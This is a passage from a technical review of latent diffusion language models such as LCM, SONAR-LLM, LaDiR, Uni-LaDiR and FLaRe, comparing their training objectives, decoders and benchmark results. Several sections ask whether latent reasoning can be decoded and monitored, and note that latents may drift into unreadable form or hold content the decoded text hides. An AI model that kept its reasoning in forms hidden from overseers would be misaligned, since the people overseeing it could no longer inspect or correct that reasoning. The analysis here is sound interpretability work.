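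Barrault and colleagues also decoded each predicted vector and encoded the resulting sentence again. The baseline's distance to the true vector rose from 0.177 to 0.237, while One-Tower's stayed at 0.236. The decoder had apparently turned an in-between vector into a definite sentence, so someone who saw only the sentence couldn't tell that the vector was in between.

Meta then scaled Two-Tower to 7 billion parameters and 2.7 trillion tokens of text. Its one-sentence summaries of BBC articles reached a ROUGE-L of 23.7, above Mistral-7B's 21.2 and Llama's 20.4. But an automatic classifier rated their fluency at 0.68, compared with 0.94 for Llama's. The human-written summaries scored 0.99, so the gap can't be due to the bias towards language-model text that Barrault and colleagues suggest such classifiers have. When the models expanded short news summaries into longer texts, Two-Tower's fluency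 fell to 0.47, compared with 0.84 for Llama.

### How much noise a sentence survives

To measure how well a decoder handles slightly wrong vectors, Barrault and colleagues took 50 million pieces of text and mixed noise into the vector of each one at nine levels:

x_α = √(1 − α) · x + √α · ε

Here x is the normalised vector, ε is Gaussian noise and α, from 0.1 to 0.9, is the noise's share of the variance. They decoded each noisy vector and compared the result with the original text, using BLEU and the similarity score of a separate embedding model, which penalises paraphrase less. A text is fragile if its scores, averaged over the noise levels, are low.

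BLEU fell faster than similarity, so the exact wording tends to disappear before the general meaning. Long sentences were more fragile than short ones. The most fragile 5% were mostly web links, references, ID codes, numerical entries and text that mixes languages. Barrault and colleagues warn that facts in such sentences may easily come out wrong.

Fragility depends on the decoder as well as the vector. Barrault and colleagues fine-tuned a second decoder on English text, adding noise to the vectors, and its output deteriorated much more slowly than the original decoder's as the noise increased. Even without noise, it reconstructed web text better, with a BLEU score of 87.5 compared with 75.7, although the encoder was the same. The original decoder had probably failed to use some of the information in the vectors. Some of the gain may instead come from the second decoder guessing missing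 words better, because it had seen more English web text. Either way, a poor reconstruction doesn't prove that the latent lacks the information.

### Training on words instead of distances

The LCM learns by reducing the distance between vectors, but the fragile sentences show that a short distance can separate very different texts. Dragunov, Rahmatullaev and colleagues (2025), in *SONAR-LLM*, therefore kept SONAR's vectors, which have 1,024 numbers each, and changed the loss. Their model, SONAR-LLM, predicts the next vector ê in a single pass, without diffusion. The frozen SONAR decoder then assigns a probability to every token of the true next sentence:

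loss = − Σ log p(token i | ê, earlier tokens of the sentence)

The training signal passes back through the frozen decoder to the model that predicted ê. A predicted vector can be far from the encoder's version without increasing the loss, as long as it decodes to the right words, but even a tiny shift increases the loss if it changes "five" to "six".

Dragunov and colleagues trained several kinds of model on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, and had GPT-4o grade the stories the models wrote. They also trained larger versions on a mixed collection of texts and tested them on summaries of BBC articles.

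| | Grammar | Coherence | ROUGE-L, BBC summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary language model, beam search | 9.1 | 8.1 | 20.2 |
| SONAR-LLM | 7.1 | 6.0 | 18.5 |
| LCM with diffusion | 3.9 | 2.9 | 12.0 |

SONAR-LLM did much better than the diffusion model on the same vectors, but not as well as the ordinary language model. These models had at most 1.3 billion parameters and far less training data than Meta's LCM, so the ranking might not hold at larger scale.

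The new loss also changes what a vector represents. In the LCM, the noise determines which of the possible sentences comes next, and the vector represents that sentence. SONAR-LLM has no such noise, so it always predicts the same vector for the same context. If several sentences could follow, the vector allows more than one of them, and the decoder's token probabilities determine which is produced.

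SONAR-LLM's loss doesn't require its predicted vectors to stay close to the encoder's, but they can't all be far away, because the model stops writing when a predicted vector points in almost the same direction as the encoding of "End of sequence." (a cosine similarity above 0.98).

Dragunov and colleagues also trained the decoder along with the rest of the model. This made no significant difference to summaries, but accuracy on a test of finding exact numbers in a long text rose from 21.6% to 41%. Much of the trouble with numbers therefore came from how the frozen decoder turned vectors into text, which fits what Barrault and colleagues had found about fragile sentences.

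### A plan without a decoder of its own

*Stop-Think-AutoRegress* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026) introduced STAR-LDM, which pauses after reading a prompt, generates a plan for the continuation by diffusion and then writes the continuation token by token. The plan is a single vector of 768 numbers that represents the whole continuation instead of one sentence. In training, this vector comes from Sentence-T5, an encoder that places texts with similar meanings close together.

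In STAR-LDM, a small transformer expands the plan into eight vectors, and a language model based on GPT-2 Large receives these after the prompt. No part of STAR-LDM turns the plan alone into text. Each new word depends on the prompt, the plan and the words already written, so a detail in the continuation may not come from the plan.

Lovelace and colleagues isolated the plan's influence by calculating the probability of a continuation twice, once with a clean plan and once with pure noise in its place. For a story about a carnival, the plan mostly raised the probability of words that carried the content, such as "ring toss" and "gold fish". This method shows which words in a given text the plan makes more likely, but someone has to supply the text because the method can't generate one from the plan.

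The plan can also help to choose between candidate answers. Lovelace and colleagues encoded each possible answer to a question, added noise and measured how well the model could remove it. On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, picking the answer that was easiest to denoise was right 48.7% of the time, compared with 35.2% for picking by word probabilities. Word probabilities did better on HellaSwag, which asks for the most likely continuation of a scene, scoring 44.0% compared with 37.9% for denoising.

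Small classifiers can detect some properties, such as sentiment and toxicity, in a noisy plan, and they become more accurate as the noise decreases. Lovelace and colleagues use them to steer the plan towards a chosen sentiment during denoising. A reader could also use them to monitor a plan without decoding it, but only for properties that someone has trained a classifier to detect.

STAR-LDM's continuations of web text had a MAUVE score of 0.946, compared with 0.852 for GPT-2 Large. Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged STAR-LDM's story endings more coherent than those of the larger GPT-2 XL more than 70% of the time. STAR-LDM had also trained on 16 billion tokens of recent web text that weren't in GPT-2's training data, so the plan may not account for the whole improvement.

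A latent can hold a plan that decodes into readable text. In one experiment, Barrault and colleagues trained an LCM to generate the vector of a short topic description at each paragraph break, before generating the next paragraph. The descriptions are ordinary text encoded in SONAR's space, so the usual decoder can convert their vectors back into words. Coherence rose only slightly, from 2.74 to 2.82 out of 5.

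### Decoders that correct the latent

Comparing different decoders on the same latents helps separate what the decoder contributes from what the latent holds. *TEncDM* (Shabalin, Meshchaninov and colleagues, 2024) made this comparison. Its latent is the uncompressed output of BERT, a pretrained encoder, which has 768 numbers for every token.

BERT's output vectors also carry information about the surrounding words, unlike its plain word vectors, which are the same in every context. Diffusion worked better on the output vectors. MAUVE rose from 0.600 to 0.762 on generated stories and from 0.378 to 0.874 on Wikipedia text.

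Shabalin and colleagues compared a simple decoder that treats each vector separately with a transformer that considers them all. They trained both on clean latents and on noisy ones, then had every decoder translate the same generated latents into stories. These were the resulting perplexities:

| Decoder | Trained on clean latents | Trained on noisy latents |
|---|---|---|
| Each vector separately | 39.7 | 31.2 |
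| All vectors together | 34.2 | 29.1 |

Adding noise during training helped more than letting the decoder see the context. Its effect was much larger on Wikipedia text, where it raised the transformer decoder's MAUVE from 0.526 to 0.874. The latents were identical in both cases, so the quality of the text reflects the decoder as much as the diffusion model.

The noise was also heavier than it sounds. Shabalin and colleagues trained the decoder on latents from t = 0 to t = 0.15, but their schedule adds noise quickly. The clean latent's share of the variance is

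1 / (1 + 81 · tan²(πt/2))

which is 47% at t = 0.075 and only 18% at t = 0.15. So about half of the decoder's training examples contained more noise than signal.

For tasks such as summarisation, TEncDM's decoder attends to the source text as well as the latent. A correct name in a summary could therefore have come straight from the article, whereas in LD4LG it has to pass through the latent.

Cosmos, from several of the same researchers, compresses BERT's vectors into a fixed number of slots. Reconstruction turned out to be the easy part. Meshchaninov and colleagues compressed 512 tokens of Wikipedia text into 16 slots and recovered every token. But when they trained an autoencoder for reconstruction alone, a diffusion model on its latents wrote poor stories. *DiLaDiff* describes the same problem. Meshchaninov and colleagues added further kinds of training one after another, using 16 slots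 for 128 tokens:

| Autoencoder training | MAUVE | Round-trip difference |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruct the tokens | .294 | .721 |
| Also reconstruct BERT's vectors | .464 | .619 |
| Also hide or add noise to BERT's vectors | .767 | .582 |
| Also drop 40% of the numbers in the latent | .836 | .499 |

For the last column, they decoded a generated latent, encoded the resulting text and calculated the mean squared difference between the two latents. If the decoded text determined the latent completely, the difference would be zero. Cosmos normalises its latents so that each number has a variance of 1, which means two unrelated latents would differ by 2 on average. The measured difference of 0.499 is about a quarter of that. It could be harmless error from the diffusion model or content that the decoder left out of the text.

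With all these additions, the Cosmos decoder can recover a text almost perfectly after noise with a standard deviation of 1 is added to every number in the text's latent. Many different latents must therefore decode to the same text. This makes the output more reliable, but latents that decode to the same text can still differ in ways that affect another part of a model.

Cosmos's "8-fold compression" counts slots, with 128 tokens encoded into 16 slots. Each slot has 768 numbers, so Cosmos uses 96 numbers per token, three times as many as LD4LG or PLANNER. Quality falls with fewer slots, from a MAUVE of 0.940 with 128 slots to 0.901 with 32 and 0.403 with 8. Even with 16 slots, Cosmos scored higher than GPT-2. Meshchaninov and colleagues recommend 4-fold compression. They found that 16 slots are enough to reconstruct 512-token texts, but that generating texts of that length with 16 slots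 gave implausible output.

Compression saves time on long texts. Cosmos with 128 slots took 36.6 seconds to generate 512-token texts, compared with 42.8 for GPT-2 and 102 for LD4LG. For 128-token texts, GPT-2 was faster, at 1.2 seconds compared with 5.8 for Cosmos with 16 slots.

### Back to one latent per token

*Continuous Latent Diffusion Language Model* (Guo, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) introduced Cola DLM, a system from ByteDance. Its VAE produces one latent vector for each token, so it doesn't shorten the text, and both the encoder and the decoder work strictly from left to right.

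This order ties each vector to its own token. The encoder can't store information about a token in earlier vectors, because it computes them without access to that token, and the decoder can't use later vectors to recover it. Any information about the token that the preceding text doesn't provide must therefore be in its own vector. In a compressed latent like Cosmos's, that information could be in any slot.

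TextLDM also keeps one latent per token, so a person can follow a single word through denoising, as in Diffusion-LM. TEncDM's results suggest that this would work fairly well, since the decoder that treated each vector separately (31.2) did almost as well as the one that saw them all (29.1). But the vectors can also carry context, which a list of the decoded words may not reveal.

Cola DLM uses flow matching to generate its latents in blocks. It generates the vectors within a block together, and each block depends on the finished ones before it. The decoder then produces the answer from the generated latents and the prompt's latents, so here too the prompt can influence the wording directly.

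The other new element is joint training. The builders of LD4LG, PLANNER and Cosmos finished the autoencoder before training the diffusion model. Guo and colleagues train Cola DLM's autoencoder first and then continue training it together with the diffusion model. To explain what the two parts have to achieve, they split the average training objective, which training tries to maximise, into three terms:

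E[log p(x | z)] − I(X; Z) − KL( q̄(z) ‖ p(z) )

The familiar first two terms reward reconstruction and penalize information in the latents, which is written here as the mutual information I(X; Z) between texts and latents. The last term measures how far the overall distribution of the encoder's latents, q̄, is from the distribution that the diffusion model generates, p. If the encoder is frozen, only the diffusion model can reduce this gap. In joint training, the encoder can also reduce it by producing latents that the diffusion model can generate more easily.

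The reconstruction loss keeps the encoder from taking this too far and giving every text almost the same latent. Training on hidden-token prediction as well helps the latents keep their meaning. Another penalty keeps the encoder close to a reference version so that the latents don't drift. Drift would also be a problem for anyone reading the latents, because a decoder trained with an early version of the encoder could decode latents from a later one incorrectly.

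Guo and colleagues compared Cola DLM on eight benchmarks with an autoregressive model and with LLaDA, a masked diffusion model. All three had about 2 billion parameters. The largest training runs used about 2,000 EFLOPs (2 × 10²¹ operations), enough to train an ordinary model of this size on roughly 170 billion tokens by the common rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token. Guo and colleagues report that Cola DLM improves strongly with scale, and that its estimated likelihoods don't reliably indicate the quality of the text it generates.

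| System | What one latent stands for | Size | Who trained the decoder | Can the decoder work from the latent alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LCM | One sentence | 1,024 numbers | Meta, earlier and mainly for translation | Yes |
| SONAR-LLM | The next sentence, possibly with several options open | 1,024 numbers | Same frozen decoder as the LCM | Yes |
| STAR-LDM | A plan for the continuation | 768 numbers | No separate decoder; the language model trains with the diffusion model | No, it also uses the prompt |
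| TEncDM | A text, with one vector per token | 768 numbers per token | The TEncDM team, on noisy latents | Yes for stories; for summaries it also uses the article |
| Cosmos | A text of up to 128 tokens, in the 8-fold version | 16 slots of 768 numbers | The Cosmos team, together with the compressor | Yes |
| Cola DLM | A block of text, with one vector per token | One vector per token | The Cola DLM team, partly alongside the diffusion model | It also uses the prompt's latents |

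## How does LaDiR reason with denoised blocks?

The models described so far generate latents and decode them into text. LaDiR, which Kang and colleagues presented at the ICLR machine learning conference in 2026, generates latents that represent the steps of a solution. On math problems, it then answers the question from those latents without using its decoder.

### One sentence per block

For mathematics, Kang and colleagues started from Llama 3.1 8B, an ordinary language model from Meta, and trained on 585,000 solved problems from the DART-MATH collection. Each solution contains the phrase "The answer is". They treated everything before the phrase as reasoning and everything after it as the answer, then split the reasoning into blocks of one sentence each.

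The encoder is a copy of Llama with all its weights fine-tuned. Like FLaRe's encoder, it fills the slots from its final states at a few learned placeholders. The decoder is another copy of Llama, but with frozen weights. It can't adapt to the latents, so the encoder has to learn to produce vectors that make an unmodified Llama write the right sentence.

During training, random tokens replace 30% of the encoder's input tokens, as in PLANNER. Training also adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 3 to the latent. This noise would obscure latents on the scale of a standard Gaussian, but the KL penalty is so weak that the encoder can probably spread its latents much more widely.

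Both kinds of corruption made the final answers much more accurate. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, LaDiR scored 84.2% with both, 68.3% without the latent noise and 70.2% without the random tokens. Too much of either lowered accuracy, to 79.4% with a noise standard deviation of 5 and to 32.4% with 70% of the tokens replaced.

The number of slots is a similar compromise. With one slot per block, the decoder couldn't reconstruct the sentence well. Reconstruction was nearly perfect at six slots, but with more than six, the latents became harder for the diffusion model to predict and the answers got worse. The paper gives both four and six as the number finally used. The difference matters to anyone who wants to read the blocks, because four slots may lose details that six would keep.

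Kang and colleagues also tried longer blocks, with four slots for every sentence in the block. Accuracy on GSM8K fell to 78.4% with two sentences per block and 72.0% with three. On MATH, a set of high-school competition problems, it fell from 45.2% with one sentence to 39.6% with two and 36.1% with three. Since the space per sentence stayed the same, the longer blocks probably did worse because they are harder to generate. The most accurate arrangement also gives each reasoning step its own latent, which is convenient for readers.

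### From the question to the answer

A third copy of Llama does the reasoning. It reads the question and a marker that opens a block, then denoises the first block from pure noise. Attention runs both ways within a block but only backwards across blocks, so the second block can use the question and the first block.

After each block, a small classifier chooses whether to open another block or start the answer, so the number of blocks can vary with the problem. Once it chooses the answer, the network that denoised the blocks writes ordinary text, one token at a time. In this role the network is the answer reader, and it can attend to the question, all the finished blocks and the answer tokens already written.

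When a solution has several blocks, LaDiR can revise only the one-sentence block it is currently denoising. The first two blocks are final by the time it starts the third, so a mistake in the second stays in the context of all the later ones, much as a bad sentence does in a written chain of thought. This limits the ability to revise earlier work, which Kang and colleagues present as a major advantage over autoregressive models.

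The reasoning model learns its three jobs together, with a loss for each:

loss = λ_FM · L_FM + λ_Ans · L_Ans + λ_Spec · L_Spec

L_FM is the flow-matching loss on the latents. L_Ans is the usual loss for predicting the answer's tokens, and L_Spec penalizes wrong choices between another block and the answer. L_FM has a weight of 5 and L_Ans has a weight of 1. The paper gives L_Spec a weight of 2 in one part and 1 in another.

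None of these losses involves the decoder. But the flow-matching loss pulls the generated latents towards the encoder's latents, which the frozen decoder can decode well. The decoder should therefore be able to decode the generated latents too, as long as they stay close enough to the encoder's.

### Training on its own blocks

In the first stage of training, the model learns to generate each block from correct earlier blocks, a method called teacher forcing. For the fourth block, for example, the encoder produces the first three from the real solution. This is efficient, but it doesn't prepare the model for actual use, where it generates the first three blocks itself and they may contain errors that make each following block harder to get right.

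The second stage, rollout training, starts every block from noise instead. The model generates as many blocks as the real solution has, then answers from them. To save time, it takes 10 denoising steps per block rather than 50. The gradient of the answer loss passes back through all these steps, so a wrong answer changes both how the model denoises the latents and how it reads them. In FLaRe, Ouali and colleagues, who reimplemented LaDiR as a baseline, also pass the answer loss back through every denoising step.

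LaDiR's second training stage, rollout training, accounts for much of its accuracy. Without it, the score fell from 84.2% to 57.8% on GSM8K and from 45.2% to 30.7% on MATH. Kang and colleagues attribute the gain to less accumulation of errors, which seems likely. But this stage also trains the answer reader on imperfect latents and lets the answer loss change the latents directly. The experiment removed the whole stage, so it doesn't show how much each effect contributes.

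If the answer loss moves a latent towards whatever helps the answer reader, the latent could become more useful while the sentence decoded from it stays the same or gets worse. The flow-matching loss, which Kang and colleagues kept in the second stage to stop the latents from collapsing, works against this, but nothing in the training checks the decoded sentence itself.

### Keeping parallel solutions apart

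LaDiR can work on the same problem many times in parallel, starting from different noise. To make the attempts differ more, Kang and colleagues draw the starting noise from a wider distribution and add a repulsion term at each denoising step. For latent z_i, the term is

F(z_i) = Σ_(j≠i) 2 · (1 − d²/σ²) · exp(−d²/σ²) · (z_i − z_j)

where d is the distance between z_i and z_j, and σ is the median distance between all pairs in the batch. For two latents at half the median distance, the number in front of (z_i − z_j) is about 1.17, so the term pushes them apart. At exactly the median distance it is zero. At one and a half times the median it is about −0.26, so by this formula distant latents pull slightly towards each other. The overall effect is to spread out crowded latents without scattering the rest too far.

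The strength of the term is proportional to t. It is greatest at pure noise, when the direction of a solution is not yet settled, and falls to zero as the latent becomes clean.

On the number puzzle Countdown, doubling the scale of the starting noise improved both variety and accuracy, but tripling it hurt accuracy. Maximum repulsion strengths of 0.3 to 0.5 gave the best balance, and accuracy dropped at 1.0 and above. The main experiments used doubled noise and a repulsion strength of 0.8.

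As a side effect, each latent depends on the other latents in the batch as well as on the question and its own starting noise, so reproducing a particular line of reasoning would require the whole batch.

### A solution decoded block by block

One of the paper's examples is a GSM8K problem. Gretchen has 110 coins, with 30 more gold coins than silver ones, and the question is how many gold coins there are. Llama, trained on written chains of thought, took half of 110, added 30 and got 85, which is wrong. LaDiR generated seven blocks and answered 70, which is right. The frozen decoder turned each finished block into a sentence:

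| Block | Content of the decoded sentence |
|---|---|
| 1 | Let the number of silver coins be x |
| 2 | There are 30 more gold coins than silver, "so the number of silver coins is x+30 gold coins" |
| 3 | The total is x + (x + 30) = 110 |
| 4 | Combining terms gives 2x + 30 = 110 |
| 5 | Subtracting 30 gives 2x = 80 |
| 6 | Dividing by 2 gives x = 40 |
| 7 | Gretchen has 30 + 40 = 70 gold coins |

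The decoder receives each block without the question or the other blocks, so Gretchen's name, the total of 110 and the choice of x as the unknown almost certainly came from the latents. In this respect, LaDiR's blocks are easier to interpret than TEncDM's summaries, where the decoder can copy a name from the article.

The second sentence mistakenly gives the number of silver coins as x + 30. The first block set that number to x, and x + 30 should be the number of gold coins. Yet the third block has the right equation, and everything after it is correct. A written chain of thought can also recover from a mistake like this, but here there are two possible explanations, and we can't tell from the text which is right. The latent may have held the right relationship and the decoder worded it wrongly. Or the latent itself may have been muddled, and the model worked out the third block from the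 question and the first block.

### Mathematics without the decoder

Kang and colleagues tested LaDiR on seven mathematics benchmarks. It trained on problems similar to those in GSM8K and MATH, while the other five cover different material, from college courses to olympiads. In the current version of the paper, these are the average shares of problems solved in one attempt:

| System | Average accuracy |
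|---|---|
| LaDiR | 43.5% |
| Llama trained on written chains of thought | 41.3% |
| LaDiR without rollout training | 27.9% |
| LD4LG | 15.7% |
| PLANNER | 13.6% |

Here, LD4LG and PLANNER used FLAN-T5 as the encoder and the 8-billion-parameter Llama as the decoder, and were trained on the same reasoning data. Their low scores therefore aren't simply due to the smaller language models in their original versions. Even without rollout training, LaDiR scored about 12 points higher than LD4LG, and rollout training added about 16 more. Having a latent for each sentence may explain some of the 12-point gap, but LaDiR also uses a different encoder and writes answers differently.

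The advantage over written reasoning is small and uneven. An earlier version of the paper, with averages of 41.8% and 40.4%, gave these results for each benchmark:

| Benchmark | Number of problems | Written chain of thought | LaDiR |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 500 | 43.1 | 45.2 |
| GSM8K | about 1,300 | 84.5 | 84.2 |
| Gaokao 2023 | 30 | 30.7 | 33.4 |
| DeepMind Mathematics | about 1,000 | 47.8 | 46.3 |
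| College Math | about 2,800 | 45.7 | 48.6 |
| OlympiadBench | 675 | 10.1 | 11.9 |
| TheoremQA | 800 | 21.2 | 22.9 |

LaDiR was slightly behind on two of the seven benchmarks. Its lead on the Gaokao, the Chinese university entrance exam, is less than one problem. The results are evidence that latent reasoning can match written reasoning in a model of this size, but weaker evidence that it is better.

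All these scores measure the answer reader, so 84.2% on GSM8K doesn't mean that 84.2% of the decoded solutions were correct or even made sense.

The scores suggest that the latents contain a lot of useful reasoning. When Kang and colleagues trained Llama to answer GSM8K problems without writing any reasoning, it solved only 16.4% of them. LaDiR's answer reader also writes only a short final answer, so most of the difference probably comes from the blocks. But a model with extra "pause" tokens, which add computation but no content, scored 83.9%. It isn't clear from the description of this baseline whether the model also wrote out its reasoning. If it didn't, much of LaDiR's gain could come from extra computation rather than from what the latents contain.

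LaDiR's lead was larger with many attempts per problem. The paper's earlier version reports that, with 100 tries, LaDiR got at least one right answer on 6.1 percentage points more of the problems, on average, than the model that writes out its reasoning. For MATH, the paper's main results and its speed comparison give different figures for LaDiR's success within 100 tries, and the main results are safer to use.

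More denoising steps also helped. Across the seven benchmarks, going from 5 to 10 steps raised average accuracy by 11.7 points, and going from 10 to 50 added another 9.8. But each step takes time. On MATH, with the same hardware and eight problems at once, the speeds and single-attempt scores were as follows:

| System | Seconds per problem | Accuracy on MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Written chain of thought | 4.7 | 43.1 |
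| LaDiR, 10 steps | 4.9 | 42.9 |
| LaDiR, 30 steps | 14.8 | 44.9 |

LaDiR is about as fast as written reasoning only when it uses 10 denoising steps, and with that few it loses its advantage in single-attempt accuracy. At the same rate, 50 steps would take about 25 seconds. Compression shortens the sequence, but the model must reprocess each block at every step.

### Countdown, where the decoded text is the output

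In a Countdown puzzle with the numbers 97, 38, 3 and 17 and a target of 14, one solution is 97 − 38 = 59, 59 − 17 = 42 and 42 ÷ 3 = 14. Kang and colleagues built 500,000 puzzles and tested the models on targets that hadn't appeared in training.

For Countdown, LaDiR turns off the answer reader and uses only the first stage of training, without rollouts. The diffusion model generates a single block of four slots for the entire solution, and the decoder turns that block into equations, which are the output. Accuracy on Countdown therefore directly measures whether the decoded text is right, unlike accuracy in mathematics.

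| System | 4 numbers, 1 try | 4 numbers, 100 tries | Different solutions found | 5 numbers, 1 try | 5 numbers, 100 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, fine-tuned | 46.7 | 65.3 | 3.0 | 8.9 | 15.4 |
| LLaDA 8B, fine-tuned | 51.2 | 75.2 | 5.4 | 34.4 | 45.2 |
| MGDM | 91.5 | 95.2 | 3.2 | 46.6 | 70.4 |
| LaDiR | 76.6 | 96.4 | 7.3 | 38.5 | 75.2 |

The middle column is the average number of distinct valid solutions found in 100 tries at a four-number puzzle. LaDiR did far better than the autoregressive Llama, and the gap was just as large with five numbers. MGDM, a small masked diffusion model built for this kind of puzzle, did much better than LaDiR with one try, but LaDiR matched it when both had 100.

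In Countdown, LaDiR puts the whole solution in one block and denoises all the equations together. It can therefore adjust the first equation to fit the last, whereas an autoregressive model has to commit to the first before generating the rest. The decoded text changes between denoising steps until it reaches the final solution. The mathematics version of LaDiR puts each sentence in a separate block, so it can't revise the whole solution at once.

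Diffusion also improved accuracy here. A version without diffusion, which predicted the clean latent directly by minimizing the squared error, solved 46.0% of the four-number puzzles, about as many as the ordinary Llama. Predicting the clean latent within a diffusion process raised this to 53.0%, predicting the noise raised it to 58.0%, and flow matching raised it to 73.5%.

A latent can therefore hold a full chain of exact arithmetic, which a frozen language model decodes into correct equations more than three-quarters of the time. That is better than PLANNER's trouble with digits might have suggested. But Countdown solutions are short and share one form, and the model only has to produce text that decodes correctly. In mathematics, training also shapes the sentence blocks to suit the answer reader, and the results don't show whether those blocks decode as reliably.

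### One large block for code

Kang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LaDi-RL*, tested the approach on programming and added reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its own successful attempts. They replaced the sentence blocks with a single large block, for example of 64 slots, that represents a whole chain of thought, usually fewer than 1,000 tokens long. They found this adequate for reconstructing short chains.

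Before reinforcement learning, this version of LaDiR did slightly better than ordinary fine-tuning of the same model, Qwen3-8B. It solved 66.8% of the problems in MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises, compared with 63.3% for the fine-tuned model. LaDiR also scored higher on HumanEval, a similar test (87.4% vs. 84.6%), and on the harder LiveCodeBench (41.0% vs. 39.5%).

The answer reader has a bigger role here because the "answer" is an entire program. If the program fails its tests, the cause may be the latent or the way the answer reader turned it into code. To separate these causes, Kang and colleagues generate four latents for each problem and four programs from each latent. Each latent's score is the average reward of its four programs, and the differences among those four rewards are used to train the answer reader.

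This scheme averaged 77.1% over five programming tests, compared with 67.7% for ordinary reinforcement learning on text. Using four latents but only one program from each gave 68.5%, and using one latent with four programs gave 63.5%. Variety in the latents therefore mattered more than variety in the programs, but combining the two worked much better than either alone. One latent can evidently lead to both good and bad programs, so even if we could interpret the latent perfectly, we couldn't predict exactly what the answer reader will write.

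The latents also led to more varied strategies. GPT-5 classified 52% of the sampled solutions as distinct approaches, compared with 18% after reinforcement learning on text and 29% for the original model.

These changes make the reasoning harder to inspect. Decoding the large block gives the whole chain at once, with no separate latent for each step. The reinforcement learning objective rewards programs that work but has no term that keeps the latents close to the encoder's. Over a long training run, the latents could drift until the decoder can no longer turn them into readable text, even as the programs improve.

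### Images, robots and a different kind of encoder

*Uni-LaDiR* (Kang, Zhang et al., 2026) extended the method beyond text. Some visual problems are easier to solve with pictures among the reasoning steps, and a robot may need to predict what its camera will see or where its arm will be. Uni-LaDiR represents text, images, 3D scans and robot states in one shared space, while other latent models usually use a different space for each. Each block again has four slots of 512 numbers.

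The bigger change for readability is in what the encoder learns. LaDiR's encoder trains first, and its latents have to contain enough for the decoder to reconstruct the original sentence. Uni-LaDiR has no such requirement. Its blocks have to help the model predict the *next* steps and the final output:

loss = Σ_(i=2..K) ℓ(predicted step i, true step i) + λ_y · L_out + λ · L_diff

K is the number of steps. The model predicts step i from the task and the blocks before i. The error ℓ is the usual token loss if the step is text, and a squared distance if it is an image, a scan or a robot state. L_out measures errors in the final answer or action, and L_diff is the flow-matching loss.

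Suppose one step describes a red cup to the left of a plate, and the rest of the solution depends only on where the cup is. Training encourages LaDiR's encoder to keep the colour, because the decoder must write it. Uni-LaDiR's encoder can drop the colour, and it may also store useful information that was only implicit in the step.

The encoder and the diffusion model train together, as in Cola DLM, and in LaDiR they also share weights. Kang and colleagues stop the diffusion loss from changing the target latents directly, but the loss still affects the encoder through the shared weights.

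Both changes improved performance. Averaged over six benchmarks, joint training scored 12.7% higher, in relative terms, than training the encoder first and then freezing it. Predicting later steps beat reconstructing the current one by 9.2 percentage points with the shared encoder, and by 6.6 with a separate encoder for each kind of data. In these tests, requiring the latent to preserve its own step made the model less accurate, so the best latents for reasoning may not be the easiest to read.

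The full system, built on the image-and-text model Qwen2.5-VL-7B, performed as follows. Each figure is an average of accuracy or, for the robots, of successful attempts:

| Task | Strongest earlier latent method | Uni-LaDiR |
|---|---|---|
| Seven tests of visual perception and search | 74.9 (Mull-Tokens) | 78.5 |
| Four tests of visual mathematics and logic | 45.7 (ILVR) | 49.0 |
| Ten robot tasks in RLBench | 82.0 (LaST0) | 87.0 |
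| Robot tasks in LIBERO | 98.7 (PearlVLA) | 99.2 |

The robot tasks used a smaller model with 3.3 billion parameters. On the visual tests, each method had its own training data and procedure, so the gains may not come only from the latents. The RLBench comparison is fairer because LaST0 used the same underlying model and demonstrations, but a separate latent space for each kind of data. There was little room left for improvement on LIBERO.

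Kang and colleagues also tested whether Uni-LaDiR uses its latents at all, since other researchers had found that some latent reasoning models do just as well when their latents are bypassed. They altered the generated blocks before the model gave its output and left the input unchanged:

| Blocks | V* (finding details in images) | RLBench |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 89.5 | 87.0 |
| In a random order | 65.8 | 65.0 |
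| All set to zero | 55.8 | 55.0 |
| Taken from another problem | 50.8 | 51.0 |

The output clearly depends on the blocks, but setting them to zero probably overstates how much information they contribute. Doing so lowered accuracy on V* well below the 76.4% that the original Qwen model reached with no latent blocks, so part of the loss must come from the strange input. Blocks from another problem are a better test because they are normal latents with the wrong content, and they hurt performance the most.

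The test shows that the blocks matter, but not what they mean. Kang and colleagues don't report decoding any of Uni-LaDiR's blocks into text, and the training produces no decoder for this. The closest substitute is the part that predicts the next step, which could write a sentence if that step is text. But that sentence would predict what comes next rather than describe what the block contains, and the model could base it on the question and the image as well as the latents.

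## Which training choices make latent reasoning work?

LaDiR's results show that several of its parts matter, but Kang and colleagues tried only a few alternatives to each. Ouali and colleagues at Samsung AI Cambridge tested the whole process more systematically. They trained dozens of autoencoders and flow models (diffusion models that use flow matching), usually changing one choice at a time, and published the resulting recipe, FLaRe, in October 2026.

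FLaRe compresses a whole chain of thought into one latent with 8 slots of 512 numbers. It can therefore revise every step until denoising ends, whereas LaDiR can't revise a finished block. FLaRe is trained on GSM8K-Aug, which has 385,000 questions in the style of GSM8K, each with a short chain of equations. In most experiments, the encoder and the flow model are 1-billion-parameter Llama models, and the decoder has 3 billion parameters. As in LaDiR, the network that generates the latent is also the answer reader.

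### Two answers from one latent

Ouali and colleagues score each generated latent in two ways. *Direct accuracy* is the share of questions that the answer reader gets right when given the question and the latent. For *decoded accuracy*, the frozen decoder, which isn't given the question, turns the same latent into a chain of thought, and a program takes the last number as the answer.

Decoded accuracy is usually higher than direct accuracy. After the first stage of training, they were 61.3% and 55.3% on GSM8K. The decoder writes token by token, so it can turn a slightly inaccurate latent into a well-formed chain, while the answer reader has to use the latent as it is. Ouali and colleagues conclude that decoded accuracy measures whether the model has reasoned correctly, and direct accuracy measures whether it can then use that reasoning.

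The first half of that claim is probably slightly overstated, because the decoder is a language model trained on a lot of mathematics. If a latent encodes "600 × 30 / 100" clearly but the result only imprecisely, the decoder may be able to calculate the 180 itself.

### Why the most exact autoencoder is not the best one

It seems natural to choose the autoencoder that reconstructs text most exactly. Ouali and colleagues tried latents of different sizes, trained a flow model on each and got these results:

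| Slots × numbers per slot | Reconstruction | Direct accuracy | Decoded accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 × 256 | 93.7% | 42.7% | 48.1% |
| 8 × 512 | 96.8% | 47.1% | 53.2% |
| 8 × 768 | 96.4% | 44.4% | 49.7% |
| 16 × 512 | 98.6% | 39.7% | 45.3% |
| 32 × 512 | 99.4% | 25.4% | 32.3% |

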